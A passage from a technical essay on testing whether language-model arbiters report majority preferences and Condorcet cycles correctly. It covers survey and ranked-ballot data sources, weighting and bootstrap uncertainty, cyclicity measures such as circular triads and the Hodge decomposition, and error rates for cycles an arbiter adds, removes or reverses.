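| Population 2 | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, b, a | Ranking b, c, a |

A survey that asks for only one answer can't tell these populations apart, so it can't establish the correct answer to a question about majorities.

Publishing second-choice shares as well wouldn't be enough. In a third population, equal groups rank the options a > c > b, b > a > c, and c > b > a. Each option gets a third of the first choices and a third of the second choices, as in Population 1, but every majority in the cycle is reversed.

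If more than half of the respondents prefer one answer to all the others, it is the Condorcet winner regardless of how they rank the rest. If two answers each have less than half of the first choices, either could beat the other. Wu and Chen count 15,452 country-question pairs, or 53.7% of the processed set, in which one answer has more than 55%. In these pairs the winner is clear, provided that people picked the answer they liked best. The order of the other answers is still unknown, and three or more of them could form a cycle below the winner.

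Survey organisations' records of individual respondents usually don't show how each person would rank the possible answers to a question. Wu and colleagues used such records to calculate answer shares for 78.9% of the demographic groups in their study. The rest were in 17 countries without public records. Individual records link one person's answers to different questions, but they usually hold only one answer to each, so they can't show whether a Belgian who answered "about right" would rather say "too much" or "too little".

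### Treating the answers as a scale

An extra assumption can fill part of the gap. Many survey questions have ordered answers, and it is often reasonable to assume that people's preferences among them are single-peaked. Suppose a statement gets these responses:

| Agree strongly | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 20% | 25% | 10% |

The median respondent chose "neither", so "neither" is the Condorcet winner, even though two other answers are more popular as first choices. It beats "agree" by 55 to 45 and "disagree" by 65 to 35. The 20% in the middle could decide the contest between "agree" (45%) and "disagree" (35%) either way, so the tester needs a further assumption to settle it, such as that these people are indifferent between the two.

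The assumption also rules out majority cycles, so a tester can't use a profile completed this way to catch an arbiter that hides them. The absence of cycles can be good for a group, and *Deliberative Democracy and Incompatibilities of Choice Norms* describes encouraging findings that deliberation tends to go with single-peaked preferences.

The assumption also doesn't suit every answer. "Don't know" has no place on the line, and some questions have categories with no order at all. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found 18 such questions among the 193 they took from the World Values Survey. A cycle is most plausible on these questions, and the shares aren't enough to tell whether there is one.

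### Sources that keep each person's ranking

A better starting point is data in which each person ranks several options. The largest public source of such data is PrefLib, where Xia got the profiles for his count of ties. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, counted 701 elections in its 36 datasets. Many of these elections have few options, or ballots that are incomplete or full of ties, and only 165 have at least ten options and not too many ties.

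One of PrefLib's best-known datasets is a survey in which 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi. The rankings are complete, so a tester can compute all 45 pairwise majorities without guessing at missing preferences. The tester can also make smaller profiles by deleting some of the options, since this doesn't change anyone's order of the others.

Ratings can be converted into rankings by placing higher-rated options first and treating equal ratings as ties. Boehmer and Schaar cite work by Nicholas Mattei, who used Netflix ratings to create elections with three or four films as options. Mattei used strict rankings, which are easier to analyse, but this excludes anyone who gave two of the films the same rating. People also choose which films to watch, so those who have rated every film in an election may not have typical tastes.

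A few survey items come closer to a ballot. The World Values Survey, for example, asks people to pick the most important and second most important of four national aims, including maintaining order and fighting rising prices. The two answers reveal five of a respondent's six pairwise preferences, leaving out only the order of the two aims they didn't pick. The missing preferences can still change which aim a majority prefers. If 1,200 people spread their choices evenly, 200 of them will have picked neither aim in any given pair, which is enough to overturn a lead of 590 to 410 among the other 1,000. The tester also needs the individual records, because separate totals for first and second choices don't show which choices were made by the same person.

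In *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (2022), Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues collected policy preferences through websites they ran during the French and Brazilian presidential campaigns. Participants approved or rejected proposals without seeing which candidate had made them, then ranked the ones they approved. In France, fewer than 2,000 people gave over a million pairwise preferences on 120 proposals. The participants were volunteers, mostly male, highly educated and left-leaning, so their majority views don't represent the country's.

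Their judgments were also less consistent than election ballots. When French participants sorted the same two proposals again, they gave the same order 79.2% of the time. Among sets of three proposals, 17.4% were cyclic in France and 25.4% in Brazil. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce 25%. A tester using data like this should store the pairwise judgments and not assume that each participant has a consistent ranking.

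### How often real preferences have a winner

Official elections are another source of rankings, and *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) notes the growing supply of ranked ballots from Australia, Scotland and the United States. They are a poor place to look for cycles. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections had a Condorcet winner. The table compares that result with the same paper's figure for polls on a free voting website and with two figures from Boehmer and Schaar:

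| Source | Profiles | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Sports, music charts and other rankings | 6,000 | 86% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |
| City rankings (part of the 6,000) | 500 | 37% |

The 86% and 37% come from elections that Boehmer and Schaar created from sources such as Formula 1 races, Spotify charts and university league tables. To compare the 12 datasets fairly, they made 500 elections from each, picking 15 options at random and drawing 30 votes, with repeats allowed. In the city data, the "voters" are 12 indicators of quality of life, some of which conflict because big cities tend to have both good access to healthcare and high pollution. The 37% therefore shows what can happen when criteria conflict, but it is weak evidence of how often residents' preferences form a cycle.

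In 8% of the whole collection and 28% of the city elections, there was no Condorcet winner because every unbeaten option tied with at least one rival. In the other elections without a Condorcet winner, which made up 6% of the collection and 35% of the city elections, every option lost to at least one other. These elections must contain a cycle, because anyone who starts at one option and keeps moving to an option that beats it will eventually return to one they have already visited.

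The same collection gives little support for filling gaps in real rankings by assuming they are single-peaked. Only 1.3% of its elections were single-peaked, and nearly all of those came from boxing rankings, in which the votes are very similar. Other researchers found that more than 95% of voters would have to be removed from two large datasets from the 2002 Irish general election to make the ballots single-peaked. This evidence doesn't rule out the assumption for answers such as "agree" and "disagree", which have a much more obvious order than election candidates.

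These rates determine how many profiles a test needs. If 100 new elections resembled the American ones, there would be a 69% chance that all of them had a Condorcet winner. An arbiter that could never recognise that an election had no such winner might then get a perfect score. At the American rate, it would take more than 13,000 elections to find 50 without a Condorcet winner.

The online polls are more useful, since about 5,900 of them have no Condorcet winner. But they tend to be small. Those with a Condorcet winner average 33 ballots and nine options. With so few voters, one or two people can create a tie or reverse a majority. A sensible test would use real profiles to represent ordinary disagreement and add planted cycles to get enough difficult cases.

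### Weighting the respondents

In an election, the voters are the population whose preferences count. Survey respondents usually represent a larger population, and some groups are easier to reach than others. Researchers correct for this with *survey weights*, which count each respondent more or less heavily so that each group's weighted share of the sample matches its share of the population.

Weighting survey responses can reverse a majority. Suppose a survey reaches 400 younger and 600 older adults in a country where the two groups are equally large. Option c is preferred to option a by 240 of the younger respondents and 252 of the older ones, and the rest prefer a. Without weights, a wins by 508 to 492. To make the groups equal, each younger respondent counts as 1.25 people and each older one as about 0.83. Option c then gets 300 + 210 = 510 votes and wins by 510 to 490. If majorities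 also prefer a to b and b to c, the majority preferences form a cycle only in the weighted data.

Both results are correct answers to different questions. The key should use the raw counts if the prompt is about what these 1,000 respondents prefer, and the survey weights if it is about the country, in which case the arbiter has to see the weights too. Williams and colleagues apply survey weights, while the formula behind GlobalOpinionQA has no term for them, so a tester who copies shares from one source and ballots from another could end up with a key that contradicts the prompt.

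### When a cycle may be an accident of the sample

Even a properly weighted survey might have reached different people by chance. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen respondents have these rankings, and all of them count equally:

| Respondents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 490 | a, b, c |
| 260 | b, c, a |
| 250 | c, a, b |

The sample has a cycle. Option a beats b by 740 to 260, b beats c by 750 to 250, and c beats a by 510 to 490. The first two majorities are safe, but the third could easily have gone the other way.

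A *bootstrap* estimates how much the results would vary from sample to sample. A program draws 1,000 respondents at random from the original 1,000, returning each one before drawing the next, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It then recounts the three majorities and repeats the process thousands of times. The number of people who prefer c to a will typically vary by about 16 around 510:

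| Result | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| c beats a, so the cycle remains | 73% |
| a and c tie | 2% |
| a beats c, so the majorities rank a, b, c | 25% |

A 95% range for c's votes runs from about 479 to 541, so it includes both defeat and victory. The sample contains a cycle, but the survey doesn't establish that the population does. The 73% measures how stable the result is when the program resamples the same respondents, not the probability that the population has a cycle. For the range to exclude a tie, c would need about 531 votes at this sample size, or the survey would need roughly 10,000 respondents if c's support stayed at 51%.

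By contrast, if the three-bloc electorate were a random sample of 100 people, its cycle would survive in more than 99% of resamples, because its weakest majority is 65 to 35. The size of the smallest lead can matter more than the number of respondents. If several majorities are close, the program should count the resamples that contain the whole cycle, because each majority might look fairly stable on its own even if all three rarely occur together.

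A tester who examines hundreds of close three-way contests in surveys and keeps only the cyclic ones will tend to collect samples in which the cycle arose by chance. Checking for the cycle in a second sample would help. A bootstrap also can't correct for an unrepresentative sample, such as the volunteers on the French and Brazilian websites.

Suh and colleagues use resampling to find out how well a perfect predictor of survey answers could do. They compare the share of respondents who chose each answer in the original data with the shares in samples drawn from the same respondents, using a measure on which 0 is a perfect match. On one American dataset, sampling alone produced a distance of 0.031, about a third of the 0.094 their best trained model reached. Guessing that every answer was equally popular gave 0.178.

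This uncertainty doesn't affect a test in which the arbiter receives the ballots and has to report only the preferences of the people who cast them. In the example above, 510 respondents prefer c to a, so an arbiter that reports a tie is wrong. If the question is about the whole population, the best answer is that more respondents prefer c, but the sample doesn't settle whether the population does too.

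### Reading the ballots or recalling a poll

A language model may have seen published survey and election results in training, so an arbiter may recall an answer instead of working it out from the profile, as it may with textbook examples. It could also give a wrong answer because it recalls a different year's survey.

Models can often estimate roughly what share of a population gives each answer to a question, without any data in the prompt. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models for these percentages on 144 World Values Survey questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5 averaged 0.86 across 66 countries. Its score for Germany rose from 0.88 to 0.91 when the prompt told it to answer as a German.

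Scores like these don't prove recall, because a vague guess can also do well. In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the same three researchers found that one model's stated percentages matched Mongolians' answers better than those of all but one of the 66 countries and regions. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so a nearly even guess was close to the truth.

*Speak vs. Know* also compares the percentages that models state with the probabilities they assign to the answer letters, which determine the answer they give. When the prompt told three models to respond as a member of a particular group, the two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of questions. A model may therefore describe a country's opinions fairly accurately and still choose an answer that doesn't fit the description. An arbiter that states the vote shares correctly might likewise fail to choose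 the majority's favourite, so the tester should ask for both and score them separately.

A model's assumptions about a population may also be stereotypes. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues asked a model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russian respondents had chosen that answer. The model is old, but an arbiter with a similar bias could misreport a Russian electorate's preferences even when given the ballots.

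Recalling the results of each question wouldn't be enough to reconstruct how answers to different questions are related. Williams and colleagues tested a small language model on ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. They checked whether groups that scored high on one question also scored high on others, and compared this pattern in the real survey with the pattern in the model's simulated answers. The patterns in two random halves of the real survey had a correlation of 0.999. When prompts told the model which group to imitate, the correlation between the real and simulated patterns was only 0.158. Versions trained on posts from each group did better on individual questions but worse on the pattern, with a correlation of 0.090.

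The experiment shows that a model can be accurate on separate questions and still make large errors in how the answers relate to each other. Majorities depend on one such relationship, the one between each person's first choice and their lower ones. Because the experiment used group averages and a small model, it doesn't show what a leading model could recall about individuals.

None of these experiments gave a model ballots to read. To find out whether an arbiter uses the ballots it is given, a tester can present a real profile with the country and survey named, then with neutral labels, and then with the real names but altered ballots. The simplest alteration is to reverse a 60–40 majority. If the arbiter still reports the original majority, it is relying on something other than the ballots.

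A subtler alteration keeps all the first choices and changes only the lower ones, as from Population 1 to Population 2. The published shares would then be correct for both versions, but the majority between a and b would differ. An arbiter that gets both versions right must be using information from the ballots that was not in the published poll results.

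## Measuring how cyclic a set of judgments is

A set of judgments may contain one small cycle within a long ranking, or it may be cyclic almost everywhere. Several measures quantify this difference. Each applies to one set of judgments, either the population's majorities or the arbiter's answers, so comparing the two sets is a separate step. The right measure depends mainly on whether each judgment records only which option is preferred or also how large the preference is.

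### Counting circular triads

The simplest measure is the number of circular triads. If no pairs tie, a program can calculate it from how many contests each option wins. When three options fit a ranking, exactly one of them beats both of the others. In a circular triad, none does. An option with s wins beats both of the others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, which gives:

circular triads = all triples − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all options

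Suppose there are six options. Options a, b and c form a cycle, each of them beats d, e and f, and those last three are ranked in that order. The win totals are 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0. An option with w wins beats both other options in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so 6 + 6 + 6 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 19 triples have a clear winner. Six options make 20 triples, which leaves one circular triad.

In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith used this count to define the *coefficient of consistency*:

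coefficient = 1 − (circular triads ÷ the largest possible number of circular triads)

With n options, the largest possible number of cyclic triples is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. The number is highest when the options' win totals are as equal as possible. They can all be equal only if n is odd, which is why there are two formulas. For six options the maximum is eight, so the example scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

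*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) points out that every longer cycle contains a circular triad, so the coefficient equals 1 exactly when the judgments form a ranking. For example, a, b, c and d form a cycle if a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a circular triad, and if a beats c, then a, c and d form one.

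In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) applied the coefficient to language models that judged which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should have priority. They also defined an *inconsistency rate*, the number of circular triads divided by the number of triples. In the six-option example, it is 1/20, or 5%.

The rate is easier to compare across tests of different sizes. A judge who tosses a coin for every pair produces a circular triad in a quarter of all triples on average, however many options there are. The same judge's average coefficient depends heavily on the number of options:

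| Options | Triples | Most circular triads possible | Coin-tosser's average coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 20 | 8 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 120 | 40 | 0.25 |

An average of 0.75 is therefore no better than chance with three options but well above it with ten.

If there are too many pairs to ask about, the tester can choose some at random and calculate the rate from the triples in which all three pairs were chosen. Pokharel and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased, but asking about half of the pairs leaves only about an eighth of the triples complete. Choosing the pairs by hand is riskier, because a tester who asks only about a and b, b and c, c and d, and d and a could get a four-option cycle but would have no complete triple in which to detect it.

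The coefficient also fails when judgments include ties. With four options, ties can raise the maximum number of inconsistent triples from two to four, which would give a coefficient of 1 − 4/2 = −1 when the minimum should be zero. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* solves this by counting the inconsistent triples that contain ties and dividing by the larger maximum.

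### Distance to the nearest ranking

Another measure is the *Slater distance*, the smallest number of pairs that must be reversed to produce a ranking. It is 1 for the six-option example, because reversing any one preference among a, b and c breaks the cycle.

The Slater distance and the triad count can disagree about which of two sets is more cyclic. Here are three sets of judgments about six options:

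| Judgments | Circular triads | Coefficient | Pairs to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle a, b, c above the ranking d, e, f | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Cycle a, b, c above the cycle d, e, f | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Ranking a, b, c, d, e, f, except that f beats a | 4 | 0.50 | 1 |

In the last row, a single odd judgment forms a circular triad with each of the four options between a and f. This set looks the most cyclic of the three by the coefficient, although changing one answer would remove every cycle. If an arbiter's incoherence might come from a few misread pairs, the Slater distance is a better guide to how many there were. But it gives only a minimum, because some misreadings turn one ranking into another without creating a cycle.

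Neither measure considers the size of each majority. A weighted version adds up the margins of the reversed majorities and looks for the smallest total. For the three blocs, this means reversing the majority for c over a, at a cost of 30. The ranking that remains, a, b, c, is also the Kemeny ranking. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proves a formula that explains why:

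votes against a ranking = votes on the losing side of every pair + margins of the majorities it reverses

The losing sides of the three contests have 33, 32 and 35 votes, which add up to 100. The ranking a, b, c reverses a margin of 30, so 130 of the 300 pairwise votes go against it and 170 agree with it. The losing sides are the same for every ranking, so only the reversed margins can make one ranking better than another.

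Weighting can change which pairs to reverse. In the last row of the table, suppose f beats a by 60 votes and every other margin is 10. Reversing f's win over a overturns a margin of 60, while moving f to the top reverses four narrow majorities whose margins total only 40. The unweighted version therefore reverses f's win over a, but the weighted version keeps it because it is by far the clearest result.

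Both versions are hard to compute for long lists. Madarasi proves that finding the best ranking is NP-hard even when there are three voters and they split two to one on every pair, so no known method is fast for every large case. This matters little in a small test, because a program can immediately try all 720 rankings of six options, and even ten options have only about 3.6 million.

### Splitting graded judgments into two parts

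A judgment is *graded* if it gives the size of a preference as well as its direction, as a margin does. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) shows how to split graded judgments into a part that fits a ranking and a cyclic part. The method, called the *Hodge decomposition*, gives each option a score and uses the gap between two options' scores to predict the margin between them. It picks the scores that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The predicted margins are the ranking part, and the errors are the cyclic part.

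If every pair has a margin and all pairs count equally, each option's score is its total margin against the others divided by the number of options. In the three-bloc electorate, a beats b by 34 and loses to c by 30, so its score is (34 − 30)/3 = 1⅓. The scores of b and c are ⅔ and −2. The margins then split like this:

| Pair | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 34 | ⅔ | 33⅓ |
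| b over c | 36 | 2⅔ | 33⅓ |
| c over a | 30 | −3⅓ | 33⅓ |

The ranking part puts the options in the same order as the Borda count. The Borda totals are 102, 101 and 97, and each gap between scores is two-thirds of the corresponding gap between Borda totals. With three options, a shortcut to the cyclic part is to add the margins around the loop and divide by three: (34 + 36 + 30)/3 = 33⅓.

Jiang and colleagues define the *cyclicity ratio* as the sum of the squared cyclic parts divided by the sum of the squared margins. For the three blocs it is about 3,333 ÷ 3,352, or 99%. So scores explain almost nothing about this electorate's majorities, even though Borda and two other rules agree on the winner.

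If some pairs have no margin, the method can split the cyclic part further, into loops of three options and longer loops that contain no complete triple. The longer loops would include the four-option cycle that a badly chosen set of questions can hide. When every pair has a margin, the part from longer loops is always zero.

### A cyclic part without a cycle

It is tempting to treat a large cyclic part as proof of a cycle, but a ranking can have one too. Each row of this table describes a possible electorate of 100 voters, and a negative margin means that a beats c:

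| a over b | b over c | c over a | Majorities | Cyclicity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 36 | 30 | Cycle | 99% |
| 50 | 50 | −2 | Ranking a, b, c | 64% |
| 90 | 2 | 2 | Cycle | 36% |
| 34 | 36 | −36 | Ranking a, b, c | 10% |

The ranking in the second row has a higher ratio than the cycle in the third, so no cut-off can separate rankings from cycles. The cyclic part is zero only if the margins add up. If a beats b by 50 and b beats c by 50, a must beat c by 100. In the second row, a beats c by only 2, which is enough for a ranking but not for a zero cyclic part. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, a study of the decomposition in competitions, distinguish transitive results from "perfectly transitive" ones, whose margins also fit a set of scores.

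The ranking part can put the wrong option first. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three players. The first beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, and the second almost always beats the third, so the correct ranking is first, second, third. Elo ratings, the scores used in chess, can still place the second player above the first, because winning so often against the third raises the second player's rating so much. The Hodge decomposition's scores and the Borda count have the same weakness.

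A set of results can fail a statistical test based on the cyclic part without containing any cycles, because its margins may not add up. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, found that scores alone could not explain the results in any of nine seasons of NBA basketball, but that doesn't by itself show that the teams' results formed cycles.

Tests on graded data can detect patterns that a triad count misses. Singh and Davidov simulated ten noisy comparisons of every pair among 30 options, with a cyclic pattern involving four of them. A test based on the squared errors detected the pattern 82% of the time. A test that reduced each pair to a winner and counted circular triads detected it 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate that researchers usually accept.

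The decomposition can also help identify which part of a ranking is unreliable. Jiang and colleagues applied it to Netflix ratings of six films and found that the loops were large relative to the gap in scores for only one pair, *Witness* and *October Sky*. Different ranking methods also disagreed about the order of those two films. The disagreement is less surprising because their scores were almost equal, but the decomposition correctly identifies that part of the ranking as unreliable.

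The cyclicity ratio depends on how the grades are made. For the same six films, it was 0.30 when the grades came from the share of viewers who preferred each film, 0.77 when they came from differences in star ratings, and 1.15 when they came from ratios of star ratings. A true share of the total cannot exceed 1, so readers should treat the exact figures with some caution. A tester should at least use the same kind of grade throughout.

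### The trap with yes-or-no answers

Coding yes-or-no answers as 1 or −1 lets a program run the decomposition on them, but it also makes perfectly consistent judgments appear partly cyclic.

Suppose an arbiter ranks a, b, c and answers every question accordingly. Its answers are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and −1 for c over a. They add up to 1 around the loop, so the cyclic part is ⅓ for every pair:

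| Pair | Answer | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| b over c | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| c over a | −1 | −1⅓ | ⅓ |

The arbiter hasn't contradicted itself. Scores would make the gap between a and c twice as large as each of the other two gaps, but every yes-or-no answer has the same size. The decomposition treats that mismatch as cyclic.

The error grows with the number of options. For a perfect ranking of n options, the cyclicity ratio is (n − 2)/(3n), which is 11% for three options, 22% for six and 27% for ten. A tester who didn't know this might conclude that an arbiter became less coherent as the list got longer.

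Jiang and colleagues provide a way to avoid the mistake. With answers coded as 1 or −1, the total around any three options has an absolute value of 1 or 3, and only a 3 indicates a circular triad. A program can therefore count only the 3s, which gives the number of circular triads. When the answers cover every pair, the decomposition's cyclicity ratio depends only on that number and the number of options, so it adds no information to the triad count.

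Pokharel and colleagues describe the coefficient of consistency as a summary of the decomposition's cyclic part, and say that this part is negligible when the coefficient is near 1. With this coding, the cyclic part is negligible in that case only after subtracting the amount that a perfect ranking would produce.

### Matching the measure to the answers

For yes-or-no answers without ties, the inconsistency rate is probably the best main measure, with the Slater distance added to show whether a few answers are responsible for the inconsistency. If an arbiter estimates how many voters are on each side, its answers are graded and the Hodge decomposition becomes useful. The tester should still check for cycles using the winner of each pair, since the decomposition can't detect them reliably.

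When answers are graded, the cyclicity ratio should be reported with the size of the cyclic part. Suppose an arbiter reads the three-bloc ballots and estimates that each majority in the cycle wins by 52 to 48. It has found the right cycle, and its cyclicity ratio of 100% is close to the population's 99%. But its cyclic part is only 4 votes per pair instead of 33⅓, so it has described three decisive majorities as near ties.

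## Separating the incoherence an arbiter adds from the incoherence it removes

The difference between how cyclic the population's majorities are and how cyclic the arbiter's answers are can be zero even when the arbiter has got every cycle wrong.

Suppose there are six options, and both the population and the arbiter prefer each of a, b and c to each of d, e and f. They differ only within the two groups:

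| | a, b and c | d, e and f |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Cycle: a over b, b over c, c over a | Ranking d, e, f |
| Arbiter | Ranking a, b, c | Cycle: d over e, e over f, f over d |

The population's preferences and the arbiter's judgments each contain one circular triad among 20 triples, so both have a coefficient of consistency of 0.875. Both also have a Slater distance of 1, because reversing one preference would turn either set into a ranking. But the arbiter has removed the only cycle in the population's preferences and added a different one.

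### What published tests count

Published work on cycles in language models' judgments usually reports a total and treats a lower one as better. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, and treats the lowest as a sign of strong consistency. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) measures the share of samples that contain a cycle, because it treats cycles in judgments about a single criterion as usually random errors. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares 20 models and finds that more capable ones were less likely to form cycles. The correlation was −0.67, or −0.60 after excluding models that strongly favoured options in a particular position.

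Counting total preference cycles makes sense for a model's own preferences, which have no population to match. For an arbiter, a lower total could mean that it adds fewer cycles or that it removes more of the population's real ones. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) treats transitivity as generally desirable in a judge, "especially in the absence of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences". Electorates with planted cycles are a synthetic substitute for such a dataset.

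Some developers remove cycles on purpose. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process for preparing human comparisons as training data. The process corrects raw labels, or gives them less weight, if they form cycles that contradict a trusted scoring model. But removing cycles doesn't reliably improve a ranking. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four language models judged summaries, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with human ratings of coherence. For only one of the four judges, a method that removes cycles by discarding as few preferences as possible did better than counting wins.

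No published test appears to score an arbiter's cycles directly against those of a known population. A tester can build one from published methods, including Kendall and Babington Smith's circular triads and the Hodge decomposition, but the resulting scores are only a proposal.

### Comparing one triple at a time

Instead of comparing totals, a program can take each set of three options and check whether it forms a cycle in the majorities, in the arbiter's answers, or in both. If no pairs tie, every triple falls into one of these cells:

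| | Arbiter reports a cycle | Arbiter reports the opposite cycle | Arbiter reports no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population has a cycle | Kept | Reversed | Removed |
| Population has no cycle | Added | Added | Correctly acyclic |

Without the cell for reversed cycles, an arbiter that reversed all three majorities in a cycle would count as having kept the cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) also defines positive and negative cycles but counts them together.

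The table gives three error rates:

- removed rate = removed cycles ÷ triples that are cyclic in the population
- reversed rate = reversed cycles ÷ triples that are cyclic in the population
- added rate = added cycles ÷ triples that are acyclic in the population

In the six-option example, the removed rate is 1/1, or 100%, and the added rate is 1/19, or about 5%. The arbiter made one error of each kind, but it had 19 chances to add a cycle and only one chance to remove a cycle.

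A rate is undefined when its denominator is zero. Single-peaked electorates have no cyclic triples, so their removed and reversed rates are undefined. The tester should record these as "not applicable", because 0% would credit the arbiter with keeping cycles that never existed. The three-bloc electorate has only one triple, which is cyclic, so its added rate is undefined. With four or more options, at least one triple is always acyclic, so the added rate is always defined.

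When a test has many profiles, the simplest solution is to sum the counts across all profiles before dividing. Profiles with many cyclic triples then have more influence on the removed rate. A tester who wants every profile to count equally can average the rates instead, leaving out the undefined ones.

An overall rate can also hide a few very bad cases. The judges in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* compared eight systems' summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. In the worst case, 30.4% of the triples for a document were cyclic, more than the 25% expected from coin tosses. The tester should therefore keep the results for each profile as well as the overall rates.

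Triples are not independent, since one wrong answer can affect several of them. If an arbiter prefers the last of six options to the first but gets every other pair right, its added rate is 20%.

An arbiter can remove a cycle by making either of two mistakes. It may reverse one of the majorities, or it may report a tie because it can't tell two options apart. Dong and colleagues give an example of the second mistake in which three responses form a cycle of two-thirds majorities. A scoring model that detects only one of the responses' two features must give two of them the same score. A model that detects both features can tell all three responses apart, but it still can't fit the cycle because it gives each response a single score. The tester should record which mistake the arbiter made, since better information about the options might fix a false tie but not a reversal forced by single scores.

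If the population is tied on a pair in a triple, the triple belongs in a separate table, because an arbiter forced to choose between the tied options can turn the tie into a cycle.

### A summary that removed most cycles

In *Close and Sort*, Liu and colleagues report enough results to fill in a coarser version of the table, in which each entry is a whole profile. The "arbiter" is a mathematical summary that describes each option with two numbers. The researchers applied it to 3,600 profiles, each built from one language model's scores for seven AI systems on five questions:

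| | Summary has a cycle | Summary has no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Original has a cycle | 103 | 1,146 |
| Original has no cycle | 15 | 2,336 |

The removed rate is 92% and the added rate is 0.6%. The summary captured 89% of the original data by the paper's main measure of fit, which is based on the squared strength of the preferences. A summary can therefore look accurate overall and still lose nearly every cycle. Even the 103 profiles may not have kept all their cycles, since one cycle anywhere in the summary is enough to put a profile in that cell.

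### Why pairwise accuracy is also necessary

An arbiter that reverses every preference in a ranking adds no cycles and removes none, so counting cycles won't reveal the error. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their consistency measures, which can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. The tester therefore also needs to measure *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the arbiter's answer matches the majority's preference.

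Accuracy matters for cyclic populations too. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle and d beats all three. If an arbiter reports the cycle correctly but puts d last, its removed, reversed and added rates are all zero, but it is wrong about three of the six pairs, the ones that make d the Condorcet winner.

Some AI systems may be prone to this mistake. The preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* represents each response by several numbers, and it learned cyclic data perfectly. But *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that however many numbers the model uses, there is some cycle it can't represent together with an option that beats every member of the cycle. The alternative proposed in that paper adds a separate score for each response's overall quality.

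Accuracy alone isn't enough, either. In the same example, an arbiter that always puts d first and guesses the other three pairs is right 75% of the time on average. One that ranks the options d, a, b, c is right 83% of the time, even though it hides the cycle.

### Checking the scores on simple arbiters

Before testing a language model, the tester can check the scores on *reference arbiters*, simple programs whose behaviour is known:

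- The *majority reporter* gives the majority preference on every pair.
- The *Borda ranker* ranks the options by Borda score and answers from that ranking.
- The *coin-flipper* ignores the ballots.
- The *voter follower* picks one voter at random and gives that voter's preference on every pair.
- The *voter switcher* picks a new voter at random for each pair.

The table shows their results on two profiles. The cyclic one is the three-bloc electorate with an extra option, d, that all 100 voters rank first. The single-peaked one is the seven-member council choosing a tax rate. The figures for the last three arbiters are averages over their random choices.

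| Arbiter | Cyclic: pairs right | Cyclic: removed | Cyclic: reversed | Cyclic: added | Single-peaked: pairs right | Single-peaked: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority reporter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Borda ranker | 83% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Voter follower | 83% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Voter switcher | 83% | 67% | 4% | 0% | 70% | 19% |

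Only the majority reporter gets a perfect result on both profiles. The Borda ranker also gets one on the council, because the Borda ranking there matches the majority ranking. The Borda ranker and the voter follower can't be told apart on the cyclic profile, but they can on the council, where a follower's accuracy ranges from 20% to 90% depending on which voter it follows.

The coin-flipper removes fewer cycles than the Borda ranker, although it has no information about the voters. A low removed rate is therefore good evidence of skill only if the added rate is also low.

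The voter switcher is right as often as the voter follower, but it adds cycles to 19% of the council's triples. Each of its answers comes from a voter with consistent preferences, but different answers come from different voters, which creates the cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly suggests that cycles in language models' own choices may come from several competing orderings. An arbiter that adds cycles may therefore have read the ballots correctly but answered for different voters at different times.

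### Scoring estimates of the margins

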